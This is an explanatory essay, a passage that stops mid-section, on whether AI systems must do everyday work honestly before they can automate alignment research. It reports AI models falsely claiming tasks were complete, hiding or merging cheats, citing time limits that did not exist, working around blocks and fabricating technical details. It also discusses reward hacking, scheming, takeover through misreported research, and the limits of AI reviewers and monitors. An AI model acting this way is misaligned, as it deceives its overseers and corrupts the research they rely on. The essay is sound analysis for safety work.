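# Why AIs may need to behave well in everyday work before they can safely automate alignment research

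## The plan to automate alignment research and the case for well-behaved AIs first

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend. Alignment research is the work of measuring and improving it. Researchers design training methods, test how models behave when nobody seems to be watching, search models' inner workings for signs of hidden aims, and judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. Leading AI companies intend to give much of this work to AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and work slowly compared with the systems they are trying to make safe.

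The plan is somewhat circular, because the AIs that would do the research are produced by the same training methods whose faults the research is meant to find. Some safety researchers therefore argue that the AIs must first do their ordinary work in good faith, which includes reporting work as finished only when it is, mentioning what went wrong, and not tampering with how they are scored. An AI without those habits could produce alignment research that looks sound but isn't, and people would then build stronger systems on it.

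### How training by reward can miss its aim

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI. Developers use the same procedure to teach good conduct. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains that a grader, usually an AI, compares the model's actions with a written standard of behaviour and rewards the model accordingly. He considers this very effective in the average case but brittle, because the result depends on which situations the training covered and how the model generalises to the rest.

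The score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can raise it without doing what they want. For example, a coding model can pass a set of tests without writing a correct program, by writing one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a task's score by means its designers did not intend.

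A milder version of the same problem can occur with research reports. Suppose an AI skips the hardest part of a study. If it admits this, its report scores 6 points out of 10. If it doesn't, the report scores 9 when the grader misses the omission and 2 when the grader notices. Let p be the chance that the grader notices. Saying nothing then earns an average of 9(1 − p) + 2p = 9 − 7p points, which is more than 6 whenever p is below 3/7, or about 43%. So a grader that catches two in five omissions still trains the model to hide them, even if nobody intends this and the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

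The chance of noticing is lowest on hard-to-check tasks, those with no test or clear standard that quickly distinguishes good work from work that only looks good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research, including much of capabilities research (making AI systems more able), is judged mainly by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, reviewers can ask whether an experiment fits a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, as in philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think about the work, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement there.

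Carlsmith classes a large part of alignment research as normal science and some of it as conceptual research. One conceptual question is whether a model that accepted correction in every test would still accept it once it had the power to refuse. Nobody can safely test this in advance, so the answer has to come from argument and indirect evidence. AI assistants can help a reviewer with such questions, but Carlsmith doubts that their help is unlimited. He finds it hard to imagine average online gig workers successfully evaluating new work in string theory, even with AI help. Relatedly, Pachocki notes that current algorithms generally improve models' easily measured abilities faster than abilities that are hard to quantify.

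### From Leike's proposal to the plans of 2026

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, set out the plan in 2022. He proposed a "minimum viable product" (a term from software start-ups) for alignment. This would be an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It would not have to be fully aligned either, since alignment research requires no access to the open internet. Humans would pick out the good ideas. Leike also warned that such a system might speed up AI development in general even more than alignment research, because most of the hours in experimental alignment work go on the same tasks as in other machine-learning research.

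In 2023 OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme called Superalignment, co-led by Leike, with a four-year goal. The programme centred on building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments largely by itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he expected machine learning in general to become very good at designing and running experiments automatically. His team's job was to automate decisions about what to work on, from broad research directions to which script to run next. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he based his optimism on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". Much of the later dispute is about that claim.

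OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and Leike moved to Anthropic, but work on the plan continued. Pachocki now lists OpenAI's top priorities as "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem" and keeping people involved as AI systems improve themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic has already run experiments with such agents. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully drives its own improvement, and Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". Such a theory is part of what would make an automated researcher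 trustworthy, yet he expects that finding it will require automated researchers.

### How much of AI research is already automated

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, AI agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time is a crude measure of research, and people still matter to the work. OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one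 human intervention.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. The company rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*).

In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate of how this affects the pace of progress. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9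 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Readers also cannot fully retrace the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

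METR's estimate led forecasters to bring their dates sharply forward. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three of them are members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. All the co-authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human research team in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project member with the shortest timelines, had put even odds on the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

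The group tried several methods, which give dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement in a straight line gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast, so an error in the report would carry into the forecast. The same model had earlier given a chance below 4% of so large a speed-up by November 2026, which is a reason to be careful with its new output as well. Still, the forecast dates have been moving earlier all year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is only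 a few months after the window that the forecasters now favour.

As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Doubling the speed of such tasks need not double the speed of the conceptual parts of alignment research. If AI speeds up the checkable work first, stronger systems will arrive sooner while the hard-to-check work of making them safe falls behind. The pressure to give that work to AIs too will then grow before anyone knows how well they do it.

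### The argument in four premises

Ryan Greenblatt states the case for well-behaved AIs most directly, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by a non-profit AI safety group. With Carlsmith's account of evaluation added, the argument has four premises:

1. People will need AI labour in bulk. Making far more capable systems safe will take more research, in less time, than human researchers can supply.
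2. Much of this research is hard to check.
3. AIs that aim at looking successful will do poor work on hard-to-check tasks, and the failures will go unnoticed.
4. Developers will build later systems, and judge their safety, on the strength of that work.

If all four conditions hold, a company can end up with a dangerous new model and a large body of research that appears to show the model is safe, even though no human or AI plotted anything.

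Carlsmith supports the need for bulk labour by comparing two feedback loops. Capable AIs can speed up both the development of more capable AIs and safety work. If only the capabilities loop runs at machine speed, the humans working on safety run out of time. He says the need might not arise if the alignment problem turned out to be easy, advanced AI took decades, governments agreed on a long pause, or humans enhanced their own labour, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of these. The figures from 2026 make it look less likely that advanced AI will take decades. A pause is still possible, and both Pachocki and the AI Futures Project want development to slow. A long enough slowdown would weaken the whole argument, because humans could then do more of the research, or at least check more of it.

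The premise about checking is more open to dispute. If Leike is right that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, reviewers can throw out the bad work and keep the rest. Carlsmith partly agrees. He would automate experimental research first, since people are fairly good at evaluating experiments, and then use large numbers of automated experimenters to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. He also points out that reviewers can examine how a paper was produced as well as the paper itself. Researchers can study how an AI behaves on tasks where they know the right answer, and work out how far that behaviour carries over to tasks where they don't. This is a serious reply, but it depends on good behaviour carrying over, which is the point in dispute. If an AI works carefully where graders can catch it and cuts corners elsewhere, its record on checkable tasks is a poor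 guide to its other work.

Greenblatt calls the tendency in the third premise "apparent-success-seeking", which means appearing to have done a task well at the expense of doing it well. He bases the claim on months of research work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he attributes the tendency mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. He thinks a jumble of habits that scored well in training drives most of the behaviour, and he does not think the models are carrying out a coherent secret plan. Companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem, because customers dislike AIs that oversell their work. Greenblatt expects them to fix the forms that are easy to notice and measure. He is sceptical, though unsure, that they will fix the other forms, which are the ones that matter for alignment research.

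The damage that bad research does depends on what humans still check. Developers rely on research most heavily in safety assessments, which give an overall judgement of how likely an AI system is to be dangerous and the evidence for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has argued that these assessments can be wrong even when no AI intends it. Human reviewers may catch some of the errors while they stay involved, and Carlsmith stresses that even very good automated researchers can keep working under human supervision. Handover is the point at which humans rely on AIs for safety research and decisions that humans can no longer check. Greenblatt expects that, by default, developers will quickly have to hand over nearly all safety work once AIs are capable enough.

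The second part of the argument is that the tendency itself could grow into a bid for control. Alex Mallen, who wrote most of the discussion of takeover in Greenblatt's essay, uses the term fitness-seeking for a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on doing well in training and evaluation. Training might widen such a motive from looking good on the present task to looking good over months or years. A capable AI could then gain by tampering with whatever judges it, and eventually by taking control. Greenblatt adds that the same faulty rewards could produce scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal, including by behaving well while observed. A schemer would score well in training and also look good to the company afterwards, so a company that selects models for both would tend to keep it.

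Humans can lose control on either branch without any open attack if AIs shape or misreport the work used to build and judge later AIs. We can call this outcome *indirect takeover*.

### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

The claim that AIs should behave well before they automate alignment research has stronger and weaker versions. The weakest is that good behaviour helps, for example because an AI that reports its own failures saves its reviewers time. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it gives companies no reason to delay automating the research until their AIs behave well.

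Current practice counts against the strongest version of the claim, that no automation is safe or useful without good behaviour. OpenAI's researchers already get real work from agents on tasks whose outcome they can verify. When a test can settle whether the work is good, researchers can use it to reject bad work, however the AI usually behaves. Carlsmith even considers getting top-level alignment research from scheming AIs, though he finds the idea "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require very strong checks on the output.

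The intermediate claim is that humans need well-behaved AIs before they hand over hard-to-check work, where no test can confirm the AI's own account of what it did. The four premises support this claim but no stronger one. The claim matters in practice because it sets a condition that a company could meet or fail before a handover.

Even if AIs must behave well in everyday work before they can safely automate alignment research, good behaviour may not be enough. An honest and diligent AI can still be wrong, or lack the judgement that conceptual research needs. Carlsmith warns that a company with excellent automated researchers can still give them too little time or computing power. An AI can also behave well in nearly all its work while waiting to misbehave on the one occasion that matters.

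That last possibility is why safety researchers separate average-case from worst-case behaviour. The average case is how an AI behaves over its usual run of tasks, and the worst case is the single most harmful thing it might do. Suppose two AIs each complete 1,000 alignment studies. One has no hidden goal but overstates its results in 150 of them. The other does 999 faithfully and sabotages one. The second AI has a far better average on behavioural alignment, which means alignment judged by what an AI does across its work, whatever its motives.

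Suppose a reviewer rereads 20 studies at random and recognises any fault in them. The reviewer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one overstated study, and a 2% chance of finding the sabotaged one. Now suppose that the release of a new model depends on five of the 1,000 studies. If the overstatements fall at random, the chance that at least one of those five is overstated is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If the sabotage also fell at random, the chance that it affected one of the five would be only 1 in 200, but a saboteur would deliberately target a study that the release depends on.

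The overstating AI looks like the easier problem here only because the reviewer can recognise a fault. On conceptual work, a close reading might expose one overstatement in twenty, which would cut the reviewer's chance of finding any among 20 studies from 96% to about 14%. The errors also wouldn't cancel out over many studies, because overstatements all make results look more successful than they are. A company that tested this AI only for sabotage would find none, but would still be basing its decisions on research that is wrong 15% of the time.

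## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in everyday research work

Ryan Greenblatt thinks he has worked with AIs similar to the hypothetical one that overstates 150 studies in 1,000. His April 2026 essay for Redwood Research draws on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. He found that both models often did part of a job and then suggested in their reports that they had done all of it. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated and did not make this clear in their reports. He never saw them tell what he would call a direct and obviously intentional lie, though one of his examples comes close.

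### What the models did

Greenblatt worked partly in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets the model read files and write and run programs. He also built an "orchestrator", in which a planning agent splits a project into tasks and gives each one to a worker agent. He left it running for long periods without supervision. The tasks were mostly large, difficult and hard to check.

In one small project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A") and to try some variations. He told the model that it was working alone and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so at the end. On large tasks like this, its final message was typically a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks. The missing parts tended to be the harder ones, where the model was more likely to fail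 and a program couldn't easily check the result.

The models were most likely to stop early after they had done a lot of work. A model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, was 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) for Opus 4.5 and a million for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 would often declare a task finished just before it ran out of room. Opus 4.6 tended to do so at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, even though it had plenty of room left.

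To try to prevent this, Greenblatt wrote instructions telling the model to overcome its bias towards stopping, but it often ignored them. He added a checklist and a second AI to review the work, and the model answered the reviewer's objections by citing time limits that did not exist. Finally, he blocked the model from exiting until it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. Sometimes it printed the statement when it was false, which he describes as effectively lying.

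The models also failed to report problems they had clear evidence of. Greenblatt asked one to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model told him the job was done. Another time, AIs built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. It named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

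### The async refactoring and the merged cheat

The most detailed example is a routine programming job. Greenblatt wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous ("async") code, which lets a program do other things while it waits for a slow operation. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that covered the conversion and included testing the changes.

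It then wrote async versions of most of the functions, but the program went on calling the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests all passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, it still did not mention what was missing. He had to ask whether it had actually implemented the refactor before it told him that it had not. He then told it to remove the old functions, and it did only part of this, again without telling him. Finishing the job took several more prompts.

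Keeping old code alongside new code is a normal precaution, so the first step could have been innocent. That doesn't explain why the report didn't mention that interruptions and tests were missing. Greenblatt suspects the model was avoiding changes to the test files, since developers penalise that in training as a form of cheating. He also suspects it avoided pointing the tests at the new code because they might have failed.

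In the second case, several agents worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and one got a much better score by blatantly cheating. Greenblatt asked another model to merge the approaches and describe how they differed. It merged in the cheat without flagging it, and he wasted time tuning the combination. When he asked about cheating, the model confirmed it at once. Its summary had contained enough detail for a careful reader to notice the cheating.

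This second case is more worrying for automated research, because one model cheated and another failed to report it. A large automated project would depend on many such summaries, written by AIs about the work of other AIs.

Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, and on some kinds of task the rate was well over 50%. But he had moved to harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so the comparison is weak. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, no program could score it cleanly, and the cheat was close to something legitimate. For example, someone developing a software attack may reasonably simulate one stage of it while working on another, but the models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a complete success.

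### Why he calls it apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt attributes these habits to training that rewarded each one separately. Leaving out a difficult part avoids a visible failure. Finishing early avoids any penalty for length, as well as the risk of running out of room and scoring nothing. Writing only narrow tests that are sure to pass makes work look well tested. A model with these habits will look as if it is trying to appear successful across many kinds of task, even if it has no single goal that ties the habits together. He thinks techniques such as training a model's character have not been enough to overcome the poor grading that he blames for these habits.

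An AI with a coherent hidden goal would have reason to look its best where people are likely to notice, and to keep up the deception when someone questions it. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 instead left faults that a quick check could find, and usually admitted them when asked. Greenblatt therefore does not think they were sabotaging his work. He compares their behaviour to motivated reasoning in people, who can talk themselves into believing a job is finished.

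The ready admissions are not entirely reassuring, because they suggest that the model already had the information when it wrote the misleading report. They also help only a user who knows what to ask. One reader of the Redwood Research essay thought that Greenblatt was too generous, and that everything he described would also fit a model trying its hardest to do whatever training rewarded. Greenblatt's observations don't rule this out, because either a jumble of habits or a single motive to look successful would produce much the same behaviour in models that can't yet do anything more ambitious.

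He describes a separate problem with conceptual and writing tasks, where the models hardly seemed to try. He expects this to have partly different causes.

### Why safety research would suffer more than capabilities research

Greenblatt estimates that misleading reports currently hurt safety work only slightly more than capabilities work, but he expects the gap to grow as companies first fix the faults in work that can be checked.

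Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose checkable work takes up 80% of researchers' time in capabilities research and 40% in safety research. AI makes the checkable work five times as fast and the rest only 1.2 times as fast. Capabilities research then runs about 3.1 times as fast as before, and safety research about 1.7 times. Now suppose companies improve their models until checkable work runs 20 times as fast as it did without AI, with no further change to the rest. Capabilities research then runs about 4.8 times as fast and safety research about 1.9 times, so safety research falls further behind even though its tools have improved.

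Greenblatt also points out that a model which doesn't try properly has to be more capable to be as useful as one that does. The danger from scheming depends mostly on a model's capability, so safety researchers would be accepting more risk for the same amount of help.

### From Slopolis to Easyland

To describe where this could lead, Greenblatt imagines five regimes. He calls them caricatures and expects the real situation to be a mixture.

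| Regime | What the AIs do | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| Slopolis | Produce poor work that looks good wherever checking is hard, perhaps without recognising that it is poor | People can probably notice the problem, but may struggle to fix it |
| Hackistan | Cheat often and flagrantly, in increasingly sophisticated ways | People can often detect the cheating afterwards, but can't get rid of it |
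| Schemeria | Pursue long-term goals of their own | Companies have caught AIs in the act, for example trying to run copies of themselves outside company control |
| Lurkville | Scheme, but wait for an opportunity | Everything looks fine |
| Easyland | Generalise well from their training and don't scheme | Everything is fine |

Lurkville and Easyland look the same from outside. Greenblatt says people could tell them apart if they were confident that the AIs were not capable enough to scheme undetected. That test stops working as AIs improve.

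At the start of 2025 he thought AI was heading for Hackistan. He now thinks Slopolis is more likely at the point when AIs first take over AI research completely. One reason is that current models still do much of their reasoning in readable text, which makes scheming and well-hidden cheating harder. He thinks developers will probably switch to models that reason in a form people can't read, and if they do, he would worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville.

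### One heavy user with unusual tasks

These observations are mainly the impressions of one person, Greenblatt, who was deliberately pushing the models to their limits. He accepts that working this way makes the problems more common and easier to see. He also says he drew on reports from other users, especially people outside AI companies.

Several people described similar experiences in the comments on the Redwood Research essay. A programmer wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 would break something and then call the failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking. The programmer had also never seen it complete a refactor that touched more than about 100 places in the code. As in Greenblatt's example, it would add the new function, convert some of the code and say it had finished.

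Another commenter pointed to Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper on high-energy theory. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors. When he asked it to draw an uncertainty band around a curve, it dropped one source of uncertainty that it judged too large and then altered the curve to look smoother. Before he discovered this, he had asked Claude to double-check its work, and it had found nothing wrong. So the models don't always admit to such changes when asked, at least when the question is general.

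A few other cases come from AI Village, a project that runs AI agents in public, and did not involve research. People from the project told Redwood Research that agents had marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them, and had used a chess engine in a tournament meant to be between the agents themselves.

These accounts show that Greenblatt's experience wasn't unique, but they don't show how common the problem is, because people with complaints are more likely to comment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on a later model, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives some counts. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards.) Staff had Claude look for clear mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version inside the company. In 41 of these uses, the model stated a guess as fact.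 In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 9, it worked around a block instead of stopping.

The 16 false reports come to about one in 55 uses, a far lower rate than Greenblatt describes. But this was a newer model doing more ordinary work, and the count includes only mistakes that an AI reviewer spotted. The cases are similar to Greenblatt's. In one, Claude edited a workflow for a revenue report and told the user that it had verified the change "end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

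### How company staff responded

Greenblatt was arguing against the view, common among AI company employees, that their models were well aligned. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though he granted that there were some issues.

An AI company employee who sometimes says similar things wrote a long reply to the Redwood Research essay. The employee already knew about the behaviour but now thought it was more common than they had believed. They also said that current AIs do not pursue harmful goals across many situations, scheme against their overseers, or plan their behaviour around the training process, as people had feared models this capable would. When AIs misrepresent their work, the employee said, they follow simple habits and usually admit it if asked. The employee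 considered this good news that many safety researchers had not taken into account.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less reassured by it. Looking back, he thought he would have given only about a 2% chance that models at this level would be schemers, so he learned little from their not scheming. He was also less sure that no model plans around its training, since some OpenAI models had reasoned quite hard about how a grader would score them. He said he had been wrong to expect companies to hold back models that obviously cheat.

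The two disagree less than their slogans suggest. One judges current models against the disasters people once predicted, and the other against the job companies want the models to do next. Only the second standard is relevant to whether AIs should take over alignment research, and both think current models fall short of it. The employee also wrote, "I don't think that current AIs are aligned enough to automate alignment research."

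An editor of LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, suggested that opinions differ so much because people who call the models aligned often point to their sensible answers to moral questions. But such answers are easy to grade, so a model can learn to give them and still do careless work where grading is hard.

### Misaligned or just not good enough?

Many of these failures could come from a lack of skill. A model can't report a fault it hasn't recognised, and judging one's own work is difficult. Greenblatt agrees that lack of skill explains some of his examples and not others, and that it is often unclear which.

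Greenblatt's best evidence against the skill explanation is that the models so often answered correctly when asked directly. The model that presented the flawed dataset could identify what was wrong with it. But a question can also be a hint. Greenblatt mentions that Opus sometimes took a request to look for issues as a sign that there must be one, and once kept asking him where it was. A fairer test would put the same question to models that had finished their work properly and count how often they reported problems that didn't exist.

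Anthropic says there is no clear line between ignoring a mistake and missing it. It treats a lack of diligence as a possible alignment failure, because the better a model is at spotting errors, the more likely it is to be ignoring the ones it leaves in. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity during reckless or destructive actions, and found signs that the model represented those actions as transgressive while taking them. This makes lack of skill a less complete explanation for Mythos 5's behavior, though it doesn't settle what was happening in Opus 4.5.

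The remedy depends on the cause. Greater skill would fix honest mistakes, but it could make a model more convincing if the model aims to look successful. Either cause does the same immediate harm to someone about to rely on the research. One commenter pointed out that AIs that try hard but can't do the hardest alignment work may be the greater danger, because their mistakes will look right to everyone, including the AIs themselves.

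### Using other AIs as reviewers

If models usually admit their faults when asked, an obvious remedy is to have another AI ask them, which Greenblatt did routinely. A separate copy of the model, told to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions, gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. For the worst problems, he designed prompts and reviews aimed at the specific fault. He estimated that these resolved one problem by about 80% and a related one by about 50%.

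He doubts that reviewers can close the rest of the gap. They often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and a persuasive write-up occasionally fooled them even then. When an agent chose the instructions for its own reviewer, the review was sometimes much less critical. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than honest ones because they looked better, even though they had achieved less.

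The fixes also needed his own judgement, and he expects a general-purpose version to do worse. Reviews seemed to become less reliable when the system was already using regular reviews to decide what to work on, presumably because this favours work that gets past a reviewer. Even when a reviewer rejects bad work, it may not be able to get good work instead. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive checks.

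An 80% improvement is useful to a programmer who will run the code anyway. It is much less reassuring in conceptual alignment research, where the reviewer may find the question as hard as the author did and no test will expose the remaining errors.

### Will customers force a fix?

Companies lose money when their models report unfinished work as finished. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the few biggest obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

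His reason is that companies could solve their commercial problem in several ways, most of which would do little for safety research. They could collect better training data for the capabilities tasks they care about, or make AIs extremely good at raising easily measured scores. They could also find better ways to supervise tasks on which people mostly agree, which would help with some safety research but not enough for a handover. Only training methods that make good behaviour carry over to every kind of task would mostly solve the problem, and only if the AIs were not scheming.

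Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure works. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay had learned from a supplier of training tasks, at least a month before the essay appeared, that Anthropic had issued new rules against some of these behaviours. Claude Opus 4.7 came out within days of the essay, and the commenter found it better at finishing whole tasks.

Another reader argued that much of the work that is hard to check now will be easier to check later. For example, anyone can see after six months whether the predictions in a strategy memo came true, and companies could train on such delayed results. But the same reader doubted that this would help with judging an alignment research agenda, because even two years may not be long enough to tell whether the agenda was good. This supports Greenblatt's forecast that the problem will shrink in most work but persist in the work that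 a handover depends on.

### What later models do

By Anthropic's own measurements, its models' behaviour improved quickly. The company called Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, its best-aligned model "by a significant margin". *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. A companion summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, gives figures from the model's system card. In one test of destructive actions on live systems, the failure rate fell from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of Mythos Preview's outputs, and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%.

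These rates are less reassuring for long projects, in which a model may produce thousands of outputs. If 0.01% of outputs include an attempt to get around a restriction, and the attempts are independent, a project with 1,000 outputs has roughly a one in ten chance of including at least one. A search for clear dishonesty would also miss most of what Greenblatt describes, since he complains of misleading reports rather than open lies. He also noted that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

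Anthropic later published examples of misbehaviour by various versions of Mythos Preview, possibly including versions earlier than the final one. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay quotes one example, in which a user asked why a subtask was taking so long. The model had never started it, but it made up technical details and told the user that checking on the work would only delay it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, considered the examples serious alignment failures and added in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that they did not point to any universal goal.

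By June, Anthropic could show a large reduction in one kind of overselling. Its researchers asked newer models to summarise coding sessions that had gone wrong and in which the original model had misled the user. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newest model, Mythos 5, failed to mention the problems 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos 5.

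Another Anthropic test, which used the company's internal systems, had less reassuring results. Anthropic set problems whose answers the model could come across where it was not supposed to look. When Mythos 5 came across such answers, it failed to report this about a quarter of the time, even when instructed to. When the instructions described using leaked answers as "cheating", every Claude model became *less* likely to mention using them. Anthropic also warns that its tests of diligence are short and simple, so they are less informative about long sessions, where these failures are most likely. Greenblatt had made the same criticism of the company's earlier measurements.

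Anthropic's next Mythos model provided evidence about the cause. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than Mythos 5, though he judged its honesty slightly worse overall. During training, Anthropic's recent models tried to cheat at rates between 20% and 28%, with Mythos 5.1 near the bottom of that range. The company then checked every training task that involved operating a computer and found that about half either rewarded some form of cheating or made it possible. Some tasks had rewarded guessing passwords, and the model went on to do this in other situations. Anthropic had previously checked only for cheats that older models could find.

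This supports Greenblatt's diagnosis that faulty rewards cause much of the trouble. But these were computer tasks with definite outcomes, where engineers can find a loophole and close it. They can't fix the reward in the same way when the grader can't tell good conceptual work from bad.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November, is mixed. Testers found that it communicates more clearly than its predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from the model's system card that it quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. We can't tell from that number alone whether the model was open about quitting. If it was, it wasted people's time but didn't mislead them. Its good results are also harder to interpret than those of earlier models because,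 as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of being tested influenced its choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts.

The evidence comparing companies is weaker. Greenblatt had heard that OpenAI's coding agent Codex oversold its work less than Claude did, but was less competent at loosely specified tasks. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* took the opposite view in August, calling Anthropic's models "pretty bad but less bad than OpenAI". Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models in the company's own tests. There is little evidence about Google's Gemini beyond anecdotes, such as an aerospace engineer's complaint that it guessed confidently about events after its training data ended.

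## Independent tests of AI agents on open-ended research

The evidence so far comes mostly from people using AI models for work, or from the companies that sell the models. In 2026 three outside groups gave AI agents research problems and examined the results closely. An agent can do badly on such a test because it lacks skill, because it stops trying, or because it reports more than it achieved. An agent that fails wastes some money, and if it hides the failure, it can also mislead anyone who builds on its work.

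### Choosing experiments while another AI writes the code

Agents did best when they had a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight new tasks included selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

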